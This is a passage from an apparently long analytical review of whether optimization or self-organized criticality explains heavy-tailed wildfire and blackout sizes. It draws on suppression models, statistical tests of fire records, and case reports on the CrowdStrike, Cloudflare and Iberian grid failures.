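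Progressive suppression reduced the share of each fire that burned at high severity by about 15% to 17% compared with no suppression, and it spread the burned area most evenly across fires. The direction of the bias in these simulations therefore depended on which fires the crews fought.

In the blackout and sandpile models, preventing small events changes the system and makes large events more frequent in absolute terms. Suppression bias is a selection effect that only makes large events a larger share of the events that remain. Someone who looks only at the fires that escaped suppression could mistake one effect for the other.

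### When suppression reduces events of all sizes

Suppression can enlarge later events only if something accumulates between events. Petrovic, Alderson and Carlson (2012), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response*, modeled single fires in a region divided into many parcels of land. A burning parcel ignites others at one rate and burns out at another, and firefighters increase the rate at which parcels burn out. Burned parcels do not regrow. More suppression made fires smaller throughout the size distribution.

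When parcels ignite others exactly as fast as they burn out, fire sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 1/2. Suppression made the tail steeper, so large fires became rarer, but the tail still followed a power law, and a fire could still consume the whole region. Milder burning conditions did more to prevent the very largest fires because they cut the tail off sharply, whereas a crew of fixed size has less effect as a fire grows. The PLR model also predicts an exponent of 1/2 for forests, but the fire-spread model produces it without any optimization, so finding that exponent in real fires would not be specific evidence for HOT.

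The timing of suppression mattered as much as its strength. The effort needed to keep the same chance of containing a fire grew roughly exponentially with the delay before crews arrived. After a certain delay, the fire had usually died out or escaped, and extra crews made no difference. Very small crews often failed even if they arrived immediately.

Petrovic and colleagues also simulated two fires competing for the same crews. This creates the same kind of tradeoff as in the PLR model, because crews sent to a new fire are not available for the old one. To minimize the combined burned area, it was usually best to move most of the crews to the new fire once it had grown beyond a very small size. But if the new fire was spreading faster and had become almost as large as the old one, the best choice switched abruptly to abandoning the new fire and fighting only the old one. Fighting a small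 fire can therefore make a large one worse, even without regrowth, by diverting scarce crews.

Suppression can also reduce large fires if it is strong enough to reach them. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports simulations of Mediterranean landscapes in which strong active firefighting reduced the total burned area by up to about 89%, with little difference between climate scenarios. Large fires accounted for 82% to 85% of the burned area without suppression, and for a smaller share with active firefighting. A weaker, opportunistic strategy reduced the total by only 9% to 11%. Without firefighting, climate change increased the burned area by up to 64%, which only the active strategy could offset.

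Another way to reduce events of all sizes is to remove load from the system instead of postponing its release. De Jongh, Járai and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling avalanche sizes in the Abelian sandpile model*, analyzed a controller who may remove one grain before each new one lands. Each removal carries a fixed penalty, and the aim is to minimize this penalty plus the average number of topplings. Because sand no longer has to leave through avalanches, the average number of topplings is no longer fixed by the balance between sand entering and leaving, as it was for the controller of Noël and colleagues.

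Leaving the pile alone is provably the best policy only if removing a grain costs at least as much as the topplings it can prevent. In a row of nine sites where sand can leave at either end, the average grain causes about 9.2 topplings without control. A grain in the middle has farther to go and causes 12.5, while one at an end causes 4.5. If removing a grain costs as much as 11 topplings, the best policy is to remove grains only from the middle site. As the cost of removal falls, the best policy clears a wider region, and below a cost of one toppling the controller should remove a grain whenever there is one.

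If every site is connected to every other site and to the exit, removing one grain for each grain that arrives eventually ends all avalanches. On a two-dimensional grid, de Jongh and colleagues could calculate exactly when intervention stops being worthwhile, but they could not calculate the best policy in general.

The choice of site matters too. In *Optimal local interventions in the two-dimensional Abelian sandpile model*, de Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout (2026) studied how emptying sites in a square block of full ones affects the next avalanche. The best sites to empty are a compromise between shrinking the largest avalanches and affecting as many avalanches as possible. In a 3 by 3 block of full sites with no full sites around it, a grain that lands in the block causes 9.1 topplings on average. Emptying the center reduces this only to 8.0, because its four neighbors refill it and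 it topples anyway. Emptying the middle of one side reduces it to 7.1.

Both analyses minimize average avalanche size. By that measure, one avalanche of 1,000 topplings is no worse than 1,000 avalanches of one toppling each. A controller who mainly wanted to prevent the largest avalanches might choose other sites, but de Jongh, Járai and their colleagues leave that problem to future work.

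## Records of real wildfires and blackouts

Optimization, self-organized criticality and ordinary fire spread can all produce a heavy tail in a simulation. Researchers have compared the models' exponents with records of wildfires and blackouts to find out which mechanism shapes real events. The fire records are much larger than the blackout records, and tree rings extend one of them back to the Middle Ages.

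### Two predicted exponents for fire sizes

Physicists studied forest-fire models for years before anyone compared the results with real fires. According to *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018), the first to do so were Malamud, Morein and Turcotte (1998), in *Forest fires*. They found that the areas of real fires followed power laws over many orders of magnitude. Since a simple SOC model behaves similarly, they presented forest fires as an example of self-organized criticality. They used four records:

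| Record | Period | Number of fires |
|---|---|---|
| US Fish and Wildlife Service lands | 1986–1995 | 4,284 |
| Largest fires in the western United States, from tree rings | 1150–1960 | 120 |
| Alaskan boreal forest | 1990–1991 | 164 |
| Australian Capital Territory | 1926–1991 | 298 |

Malamud and colleagues concluded that land managers could estimate the risk of large fires by counting small and medium ones, which are common, and extrapolating, as seismologists do for earthquakes. This works only if the same power law also holds for large fires.

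Doyle and Carlson replied two years later that HOT fits the same fires better than the SOC forest-fire model does. The SOC model has a cumulative exponent of about 0.15, while the PLR model with two-dimensional firebreaks predicts 0.5. A fire 1,000 times as large is therefore about 3 times rarer in the SOC model and about 32 times rarer in the PLR model. The PLR curve closely followed the data for the 4,284 fires on Fish and Wildlife Service lands, and a line with a slope of 0.15 was far too flat. The other three records gave similar results.

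The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Doyle and Carlson derived their model's exponent from geometry, but they fitted its other two constants to the data. The SOC model's figure of 0.15 is also uncertain, since Grassberger found that the model's reported scaling laws break down on very large lattices. *A Reaction-Diffusion Model of Cholinergic Retinal Waves*, which applies a similar model to the retina, notes that estimates of the exponent vary with the model's settings and lattice size. Doyle and Carlson also point out that the SOC model was not built to produce realistic exponents. The mismatch is therefore strong evidence against one simple lattice model, but weaker evidence against the broader idea that fires keep forests near a critical state.

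The tree-ring record also poses a problem for HOT, because no fire agency managed those forests for most of the period. Doyle and Carlson answer that any fire is an expanding front that stops when a firebreak or natural barrier absorbs its energy, so the same geometry applies. This may explain how the exponent could be the same, but it does not explain what would have arranged natural barriers in a nearly optimal way.

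They also report that brush fires in California match the PLR model with $b = 1$, which gives an exponent of 1. They suggest that rugged terrain breaks up the landscape and lowers its effective dimension. That is plausible, but the theory is harder to refute if researchers can choose the dimension after seeing the data.

### Los Padres and a simulator without optimization

The most detailed case for HOT in nature is *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (Moritz, Morais and colleagues, 2005), which Carlson and Doyle co-wrote. The paper examines Los Padres National Forest, which covers 8,700 square kilometres on the central coast of California. Most of the forest is chaparral, a dense shrubland whose plants are adapted to fire.

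About 800 fires burned 9,900 square kilometres there in 85 years. The largest 15 fires, about 2% of all the fires, burned half of that area, and the largest 124 burned 90% of it. The median area burned per fire was 0.8 square kilometres, and the mean was 12.

Moritz and colleagues compared these fires with a truncated version of the PLR prediction,

$$P(l) = A\left[(C+l)^{-\alpha} - (C+L)^{-\alpha}\right], \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

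where $P(l)$ is the number or share of fires of at least size $l$. The constants $C$ and $L$ mark the small and large ends of the size range, and $A$ sets the scale. The second term makes the curve bend down near $L$, since no fire can outgrow the land available to it. For Los Padres they set $C$ to 0.1 and $L$ to 1,000 square kilometres, close to the smallest and largest fires on record.

The table uses this formula to show how much the exponent matters. Only $\alpha$ changes, while $C$ and $L$ stay the same, and the count includes fires of at least 0.1 square kilometres.

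| | Median fire (km²) | Mean fire (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Los Padres record | 0.8 | 12 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ (PLR model, forest) | 0.7 | 14 |
| $\alpha = 0.15$ (SOC forest-fire model) | 3.8 | 68 |
| $\alpha = 1$ (PLR model, one dimension) | 0.3 | 1.6 |

An exponent of 0.5 comes close on both measures, and 0.15 is far off. The exponent of 1 that Doyle and Carlson had reported for California brush fires is also far off, even though Los Padres is mostly brush. Rugged terrain cannot easily explain this difference, since Los Padres is rugged too.

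Moritz and colleagues then obtained nearly the same distribution from HFire, a simulator that contains no optimization. They used it to model the Santa Monica Mountains near Los Angeles, a region about a tenth as large, as a grid of cells 100 metres wide. HFire calculates how fast a fire spreads through each cell from the slope, weather and vegetation, using standard equations that fire scientists developed from small test fires. In the basic version:

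- eight fires a year start at random places;
- four times a year, the weather switches to Santa Ana conditions, in which hot, dry winds reach 80 kilometres per hour;
- a fire goes out in a cell where it would spread more slowly than about 120 metres per hour;
- burned vegetation grows back in stages, and its fuel changes each year.

The fires in 500 simulated years matched those in Los Padres almost perfectly, except for the two largest Los Padres fires, which were too big to fit in the smaller simulated region.

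This agreement makes the PLR fit harder to interpret. If weather, terrain and regrowth are enough to produce the curve, then a good fit does not show that anything optimized the landscape. Moritz and colleagues' working hypothesis, however, is that ecological feedback has already produced vegetation well suited to local fires, so a simulator that starts from a realistic map already includes this organization. They acknowledge that no known selection process acts on whole ecosystems, and that it is still unknown whether a mechanism such as HOT is responsible.

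Carlson and Doyle's test for HOT is to rearrange a system's parts and see whether its behaviour changes radically. This would be more informative than another curve fit. In HFire, one could shuffle the vegetation map and see whether fires became much larger.

*Modelling long-term fire regimes of southern California shrublands* (Peterson, Moritz and colleagues, 2011) reports 1,440 later runs of the HFire simulator, each covering 1,200 years. In half of the runs, fires could start anywhere with equal probability, and in the other half they started mostly near roads. This difference barely altered the distribution of fire sizes, and it explained less than 1% of the variation in total burned area (measured on a logarithmic scale). In the optimized lattice forest, by contrast, a change in where sparks fall makes large fires the most common. The landscape in HFire therefore does not seem to be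 tuned to where fires start, which is the kind of tuning in the original HOT models.

Wind mattered much more. In ten combined runs with otherwise standard settings, the 1,000th-largest fire was about 2,000 hectares with no Santa Ana events and 30,000 hectares with 16 a year. However, strong winds would enlarge fires in almost any landscape, tuned or not.

Moritz and colleagues did find one dramatic sensitivity. When they let a non-native annual grass grow in the first years after each fire, fires spread easily through the grass and helped it take over more land. Eventually most fires covered nearly the whole landscape, and the tail became heavier than the PLR model predicts. This resembles the sensitivity claim, since the grass was new to the native shrubland. But the feedback between grass and fire can explain the result by itself, and it would presumably also occur in an unoptimized landscape.

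*Forest Fires*, a page by Carlson's research group at Complex Systems at UCSB, mentions the shapes of burned areas as another possible way to distinguish the theories. Both real and simulated fires in the Santa Monica Mountains were fairly compact, like the patches of an optimized forest and unlike the ragged clusters of a critical one. This is evidence against a random forest at the critical density, but a fire front that advances steadily through continuous fuel would also leave a compact burned area.

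### Testing for a power law

Most of these comparisons relied on how well a curve seemed to follow the data. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, proposed a stricter procedure. It first estimates the size $x_{\min}$ above which a power law fits best, then calculates the exponent from the $n$ events above that size. For the cumulative distribution, the estimate is

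$$\hat\alpha = \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(x_i/x_{\min})}.$$

The next step is to generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and find the share that deviate from it at least as much as the real data do. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if this share, the p-value, is below about 0.1. Finally, they compare the power law with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of event size follows a bell curve.

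They applied the procedure to 24 data sets, including one of 203,785 fires on US federal land between 1986 and 1996. The best-fitting power law covered only the largest 521 fires, about 0.25%, and had an exponent of 1.2. Even for these fires, the p-value was 0.05. An exponential distribution fitted much worse than the power law, and a log-normal fitted somewhat better. A power law with a cutoff, which falls off faster at the largest sizes, fitted clearly better than a pure power law.

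A cutoff is expected in a finite landscape, and the formula of Moritz and colleagues already includes one. The slope of their curve is close to 0.5 for fires of moderate size, but it reaches 1 at a quarter of the maximum size and keeps rising. Fitting only the largest fires would therefore give an exponent well above 0.5 even if the formula were exactly right. The test rules out a pure power law for these fires, but not a truncated version of either theory.

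The exponent also depends on the range of sizes researchers fit. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) lists several estimates, including two sets from earlier work by Aschwanden. The table converts them to cumulative exponents. The figures in parentheses are the widths of the fitted ranges in powers of ten.

| Analysis | Fires | Blackouts |
|---|---|---|
| Clauset and colleagues | 1.20 (0.5) | 1.30 (1.5) |
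| Aschwanden, 2019 | 0.53 (4.0) | 0.90 (1.5) |
| Aschwanden, 2021 | 0.77 (3.0) | 0.35 (1.7) |
| *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* | 0.76 (3.8) | 0.78 (2.4) |

The 2019 analysis used data from Clauset and colleagues. A fit over four orders of magnitude of fire size gave an exponent close to the 0.5 that HOT predicts, while a fit over only the top half order of magnitude gave more than twice that. None of the estimates for fires is near 0.15, but they vary too much to confirm any particular value.

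Records from other countries are also hard to summarize with a single law. Hantson, Pueyo and Chuvieco (2016), in *Global fire size distribution*, studied eight regions around the world and could not reject a power law in two of them. A log-normal distribution was suitable across the range of environments. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* places the two regions in Canada and Kazakhstan, but reports that wildfires in Angola also fit both a power law and a log-normal. For Italian fires, *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) found that a pure power law was acceptable only for the 51 largest fires, which covered less than one order of magnitude, and dismissed the fit as spurious.

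Hantson and colleagues say that their results do not necessarily refute SOC, because other processes could modify its effects in some areas. Proponents of HOT could argue the same. But if every departure from a theory's predicted distribution can be explained this way, a match is only weak evidence for the theory.

These results undermine Malamud and colleagues' plan to predict large fires from small ones. Two distributions can be nearly indistinguishable over the recorded sizes but give very different odds of a fire larger than any on record. Moritz and colleagues also consider such extrapolation inappropriate unless the formula includes a maximum size, because different factors can drive small and large fires.

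### How growth and terrain can produce the tail

A much simpler process can also generate a power law. Reed and McKelvey (2002), in *Power-law behaviour and parametric models for the size-distribution of forest fires*, modelled a fire as growing until it goes out. They defined the extinguishment growth rate ratio as the rate at which fires go out divided by the rate at which they grow. If this ratio is the same for fires of every size, fire sizes follow a power law.

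Suppose a fire has a fixed chance of going out each time it doubles in area. If that chance is 50%, half of all fires reach twice the starting size and a quarter reach four times the starting size, so the exponent is 1. A chance of about 29% gives an exponent of 0.5, because the fire then has a 71% chance of continuing and $0.71 \approx 2^{-0.5}$. A chance of about 10% gives an exponent of 0.15. Different chances of going out can therefore produce both rival exponents without an optimized layout or a critical state.

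Reed and McKelvey examined extensive records from six regions of North America and did not find a constant ratio. They concluded that a single power law is too simple to describe fires of all sizes. A four-parameter model in which several causes of extinction compete fitted best overall. *Wildfire Prediction to Inform Fire Management* (2013) explains that a ratio that settles at a constant for large fires would produce a power law only in the upper tail, and calls a constant ratio across all sizes "a rather restrictive condition".

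The ratio is a description, not a full explanation, because something must determine where and when fires go out, and terrain is one candidate. In *Empirical evidence for multi-scaled controls on wildfire size distributions in California*, Povak, Hessburg and Salter (2014) analyzed more than 12,000 California fires from 1950 to 2012 in 16 ecological regions. In most regions, a power law fitted fires between roughly 100 and 10,000 hectares, but not smaller or larger ones. Size distributions also differed significantly between most regions.

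The same researchers then looked for physical barriers by dividing California into patches of north-facing and south-facing slopes (Povak, Hessburg and Salter, 2018, *Evidence for scale-dependent topographic controls on wildfire spread*). The patch sizes followed power laws in 15 of the 16 regions, with exponents between about 0.7 and 1.1. In most regions, patch sizes and fire sizes were statistically similar over several orders of magnitude. If fires stop where the slope changes direction, the terrain could determine their sizes.

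To test whether fires stop at such places, Povak and colleagues compared the outer 100 metres of 10,800 fires with their interiors. They moved each mapped fire to random places in its region 500 times to see what differences would arise by chance. In many regions, valley bottoms and boundaries between north- and south-facing slopes were more common at the edges of real fires than expected by chance. Roads had the most consistent effect, and ridgetops had little. The effects were strongest for small and medium fires and weakest for the largest.

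Povak and colleagues see this as a problem for SOC, which assumes that the same processes control fires of all sizes. The largest fires tend to burn in extreme weather, when a valley or a road may no longer stop them. Part of the difference may be statistical, since there are few very large fires and any effect on them is harder to detect. Still, the terrain predates the fires by millennia, so it is an external control, which the simple SOC forest model lacks.

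The findings fit parts of HOT better. Real landscapes have structured barriers, such as valleys and roads, that stop common fires and fail in rare conditions. But erosion carved the valleys, and people mostly build roads to travel on, so neither process minimizes losses from fire. A landscape can apparently have the "robust yet fragile" pattern even if nothing optimized it for fire.

### Blackout sizes

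Power grids seem a more natural case for HOT, because engineers design them to withstand common faults. Carreras and colleagues, who built the OPA simulation, instead interpreted North American blackout records as evidence of self-organized criticality. In their account, growing demand and upgrades together keep the grid near its limits.

Clauset and colleagues analyzed only 211 US blackouts, from 1984 to 2002, measuring each by the number of customers who lost power. The average was about 254,000 customers and the largest was 7.5 million. A power law with an exponent of 1.3 was a plausible fit to the 59 blackouts that affected at least 230,000 customers (p = 0.62). However, a log-normal distribution fitted about as well, and the power law's advantage over an exponential distribution was too small to be reliable. The sizes of these blackouts therefore do not firmly establish even that the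 distribution has a heavy tail.

A sample as small as the 59 blackouts is easy to fit. If the exponent is 1.3, only about three of them should affect more than 2.3 million customers, so the shape of the extreme tail depends on a handful of events. A common rule of thumb is that a power law should hold over at least two orders of magnitude in both size and frequency, and the 59 blackouts meet neither condition. *Powerlaw* (2013), which introduces software for fitting such distributions, uses US blackouts as its example of a poor fit.

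The estimated exponents range from 0.35 to 1.30, a difference that matters greatly for planning. With an exponent of 0.35, a blackout ten times as large is only about twice as rare, and the largest blackouts cause most of the damage. With an exponent of 1.30, it is about 20 times as rare, and smaller blackouts account for much more of the total damage.

A more precise exponent would not decide between the theories either. HOT makes no obvious prediction for a grid, because geometry does not determine the relation between protection and loss as it does for firebreaks. The theories can also both be partly right. OPA combines a slow buildup of load, which is typical of SOC, with a form of design, in which engineers strengthen the weakest lines. To distinguish the theories, researchers would need evidence about how grids respond to particular changes, such as new protective equipment or a redistribution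 of load.

### Brushland on both sides of the border

Testing the suppression claim requires comparing similar places with and without suppression, so a size distribution from one region is not enough here either. An early comparison used the border between California and Mexico, where the same types of shrubland grow on both sides, but the United States fought fires intensively while Mexico let many of them burn.

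In 1983 the geographer Richard Minnich used satellite images from 1972 to 1980 to map fires in southern California and northern Baja California. Similar shares of the shrubland burned in both areas, but Baja California had more and smaller fires, while a few large fires accounted for most of the burned area in southern California. Minnich concluded that fire suppression had made fires fewer and larger without reducing the total burned area. Under this explanation, many small fires leave a mosaic of recently burned patches that stop later fires, and suppression lets the patches grow into continuous old fuel.

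Minnich's result resembles Noël and colleagues' sandpile, where the total amount of toppling stays the same and preventing small cascades makes the others larger. But winds, ignitions and land use may also differ across the border, and nine years is a short period for comparing large fires that recur over decades.

Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais challenged the idea in 1999 with records of California shrubland fires since 1910. If suppression had worked as Minnich described, fires should have become fewer and larger as firefighting improved. In the records, neither the number of fires nor the area burned declined, and the average fire did not grow. Large fires also did not depend on old vegetation. The researchers argued that a growing population had started more fires and that suppression had offset the effect.

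This comparison has its own weaknesses. Ignitions and suppression increased together, so their effects are hard to separate. Early records may also omit many small fires, and Peterson and colleagues note that the fire maps for the Santa Monica Mountains are incomplete for the early 1900s. Such omissions would make the early average fire size too high and could hide a later increase.

Later research on chaparral mostly supports Keeley and colleagues. Peterson and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that large fires also accounted for most of the burned area in the past. Shrubs become dominant again within three to five years of a fire, so a burned patch may work as a firebreak only briefly. Winds also matter more than Minnich's mosaic suggests. All seven of the largest fires in the Santa Monica Mountains between 1982 and 2007 burned during Santa Ana winds, when living plants were very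 dry.

The HFire simulations show a weak version of Minnich's effect. With 12 ignitions a year, the largest fire was somewhat smaller than with fewer ignitions, because areas burned earlier in the season blocked later fires. But the total burned area was larger, whereas Minnich had found no difference in the total.

In chaparral, too much fire may be a greater danger than too little. Peterson and colleagues warn that many native shrubs cannot regenerate if fires return too soon, and that people will probably start more fires as more of them live near wild land. Where fires are less than about ten years apart, flammable grasses can replace the shrubs. Simulations by Moritz and colleagues suggest that this change would make very large fires more common. Preventing ignitions could then reduce large fires over the long run, which is the opposite of the suppression claim.

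### Dry conifer forest

The suppression claim has better support in the dry conifer forests of the western United States. Frequent, mild fires once thinned these forests and cleared fuel from the ground. Povak and colleagues describe how suppression, together with logging, grazing and other land uses, has left many of these forests denser and more uniform, so fire reaches the treetops more easily.

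Miller and Safford (2012) examined fires in the Sierra Nevada over 27 years. In yellow pine and mixed-conifer forests, the area that burned at high severity each year increased significantly. Red fir forests had no significant trend. They grow at higher elevations, where fires were naturally less frequent, so fire suppression has probably changed their fuel less. The number of fires of at least 400 hectares also rose between 1950 and 2010, and a larger share of these fires burned severely than of smaller ones.

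The suppression bias that Kreider and colleagues describe could explain why severe fires make up a larger share of the fires that escape, but not why the number of large fires increased. Fuel buildup can explain the increase, but so can a warmer climate or more ignitions.

The Los Angeles Times article *Sierra fires worsening, report says* describes an earlier study, co-written by Safford, that attributed the worsening fires more to fire suppression than to climate. The study also found that the average patch of severely burned forest had roughly doubled in size. Climate had contributed because more precipitation helped the forest grow and higher temperatures lengthened the fire season. The contrast between forest types supports a role for fuel, but trends over a few decades cannot show exactly how much it contributed.

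Wilderness areas, where managers let more natural fires burn, offer a more direct comparison. If suppression makes large fires more dominant, they should account for a smaller share of the burning deep inside wilderness than near its edges. Records from 1984 to 2007 show this pattern in parts of the Southwest, but in the Sierra Nevada and the northern Rocky Mountains, the share from large fires increased toward the interior. Remote areas also have fewer roads and fewer crews to stop a fire once it spreads, which could outweigh any benefit from earlier natural fires.

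## Case reports of failures in large engineered networks

Investigators who study a single failure can trace how it started, how it spread, and whether protective equipment stopped it or made it worse. Lists of event sizes don't include this information. But researchers disagreed even about where the Internet's weak points were.

### Hubs and protocols in the Internet

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compares two kinds of random graph, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In an exponential network, every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked, so most nodes have close to the average of four links. A scale-free network grows one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links, so most nodes end up with few links and a handful of hubs end up with very many.

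The three physicists then removed nodes and measured the average shortest path between the remaining ones. Removing 5% of nodes at random did not lengthen the paths in the scale-free network, because nearly all the removed nodes had few links. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled the path length, and removing about 18% broke the network into disconnected pieces. On a map of the real Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5% at random again had no effect on path length, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it.

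Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, replied that the number of links per node does not determine where the hubs are. Losing a router with 50 links would split the country if it connected 50 regional networks, but would disconnect only 49 households if it connected them to a single line into the backbone.

They argued that engineers have good reasons to put routers with many links at the edge of the network. A router can handle only so much data per second, so it can serve a few fast links or many slow ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so providers combine their customers' traffic locally and send it over a few fast lines. Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network, had routers in 11 cities joined by a sparse mesh of fast links, and none of these routers was a hub.

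To show how much the wiring matters, Doyle and colleagues built toy networks that matched in how many links each router had but differed in how the routers were connected. In SFnet, the best-connected routers link to each other as much as possible. HOTnet uses a backbone like Abilene's. To measure the concentration of hubs, they multiplied the link counts of the two nodes joined by each link, then added up the products. A link between two routers with 30 links each contributes 900, while a link from one of them to a user with only one link contributes 30.

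| | SFnet | HOTnet |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the best-connected routers | Core | Edge |
| Concentration of hubs, as a share of the maximum | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Maximum traffic | 4.9 gigabits per second | 576 gigabits per second |
| Routers whose loss does most damage | Hubs | Core routers with few links |

HOTnet carried about 118 times as much traffic as SFnet, and even after substantial damage it outperformed an intact SFnet. It also passed Carlson and Doyle's rearrangement test for HOT, because randomly swapping links quickly ruined its performance, while SFnet's performance stayed about as poor as before.

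This argument against hubs at the core of the router network is convincing, though it relies on toy networks and one published backbone. It does not fully answer the 2000 experiment, because the nodes on that map were autonomous systems, each a whole network under one organization's control, not routers. *Towards attack tolerant networks*, published almost two decades later, still cites the experiment as evidence about the router network. In 2005 a participant on the NANOG mailing list for network operators accepted that the scale-free model had failed but had seen no refutation of the results from measured data. However, *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* reports that the distribution of links is not enough to determine robustness for autonomous systems either.

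Doyle and colleagues argue that the Internet's real fragility lies in its protocols, the rules by which its components communicate. The protocols let traffic route around a component that "fails off", or disappears, but offer much less protection against one that "fails on", meaning that it keeps working but does harm, as when a virus spreads through ordinary connections. Faulty updates can cause the same kind of failure without an attacker. They can also disable a large organization's whole network at once. Albert and colleagues simulated this kind of loss by deleting an autonomous system.

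### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, software that monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. This part loads early in startup to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. Between software releases, CrowdStrike sends out new detection rules so Falcon can respond quickly to new threats.

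CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of rule introduced in February 2024 to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The rule type's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code in CrowdStrike's Falcon security software supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. All 12 automated test cases also accepted any value for that input, so they did not reveal the mismatch.

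On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value for the 21st input. A validation program approved the rule because the program also expected 21 inputs. Falcon had no 21st value, so it read past the end of its list in memory and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's protective software caused the failure after the company sent the same file to its customers without a staged rollout, in which a company updates a small group first and watches for problems. Computers received the file through that software, and the failure did not spread from one computer to another. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the crash disabled millions of Windows devices, and Cybersecurity Help reported that it disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare. About 99% of the Windows sensors were online again ten days later.

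In a well-tuned system, removing a weakness should reduce normal performance somewhat, since otherwise the designer would already have removed it. The programming error does not fit this description, because neither of CrowdStrike's fixes should noticeably weaken protection against attacks. The company developed a check on the number of inputs the same day and added a check against reading past the end of the list six days later.

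The rapid release fits the theory better because a staged rollout leaves most computers without the newest rules for longer. But even this tradeoff looks poorly tuned. If CrowdStrike had sent the rule to 1% of computers and watched them for an hour, it could have spared the other 99% by delaying their update for that hour. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the update as a routine way to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so it could probably have waited.

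A similar gap in testing contributed to a Microsoft outage on 12 November 2026. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports an executive's account of a bug that had been deployed worldwide for more than three months but caused trouble only when traffic rose and server capacity fell. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in a key network gateway had stopped responding. Microsoft's laboratories had tested a different mix of traffic on less powerful machines.

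### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, where it speeds up delivery and blocks attacks. One of its services uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a bot. The model needs a file that lists which features of a request to consider. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

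On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database to make its queries more secure and reliable (Cloudflare, 2025). A query that built a file of features for a machine-learning model had relied on the old permissions, and it began returning duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software that handled web traffic had a limit of 200 to control memory use. The duplicates pushed the file past that limit, and the software crashed.

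Engineers were updating the database gradually, so some queries still produced good files. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which made the team suspect an attack. The main disruption lasted from about 11:20 until 14:30 UTC, and Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019. Diagnostic software added to the delays by using a lot of computing power to record the errors.

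The failure involved several protective measures: the permissions change, the rapid updates against bots and the memory limit. The limit correctly detected an abnormal file, but the software could not safely continue after rejecting it. Keeping the previous file in use would have been a simple remedy.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one at the time, and the same bad file did very different amounts of damage depending on how each version handled the error. The new version returned errors. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots also turned away real visitors. Customers on the old version who did not use bot scores in their rules noticed nothing.

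The outage fits the sensitivity claim in one important respect, because the fast distribution that helped Cloudflare against attackers also spread its own bad configuration file. Cloudflare had designed its defences mainly around hostile input from outside, and afterward it promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. However, the crash also depended on an ordinary failure to handle an error, and nothing in the report suggests that Cloudflare benefited much from leaving the error unhandled.

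On 5 December a second outage affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). The company then started a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" to limit the damage from mistakes. Teams could already roll out configuration in stages, but Cloudflare acknowledges that this took considerable effort and that they had not done it consistently. A new tool made staged rollouts the default.

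Making a network more robust can introduce errors. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe how a change to the way Cloudflare managed its customers' own Internet addresses mistakenly withdrew the routes to some of these addresses, which made the services behind them unreachable. VPN Central's *Cloudflare Faces 6-Hour Global Outage from BYOIP Config Error* adds that the faulty task was part of "Fail Small", a programme to make the network more robust, and that it affected 25% of the customers whose own addresses Cloudflare managed.

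### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by a 49-member panel under ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to several interacting factors. It was the first blackout in Europe to result from a cascade of excessive voltage.

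Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce it, which raises voltage. Generators and shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers voltage. Most Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that halved its output therefore halved its absorption, even if the grid needed more.

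| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power oscillates in two episodes; operators damp it, which raises voltage |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts and voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts begin to disconnect in several provinces |
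| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The cascade spread through overvoltage protection, which disconnects a plant before high voltage can damage its equipment. Each disconnection reduced the absorption of reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped more plants. This protection makes sense for an individual plant but was dangerous when many plants used it at once. The panel also found that some plants had the wrong settings and disconnected below the required voltage or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

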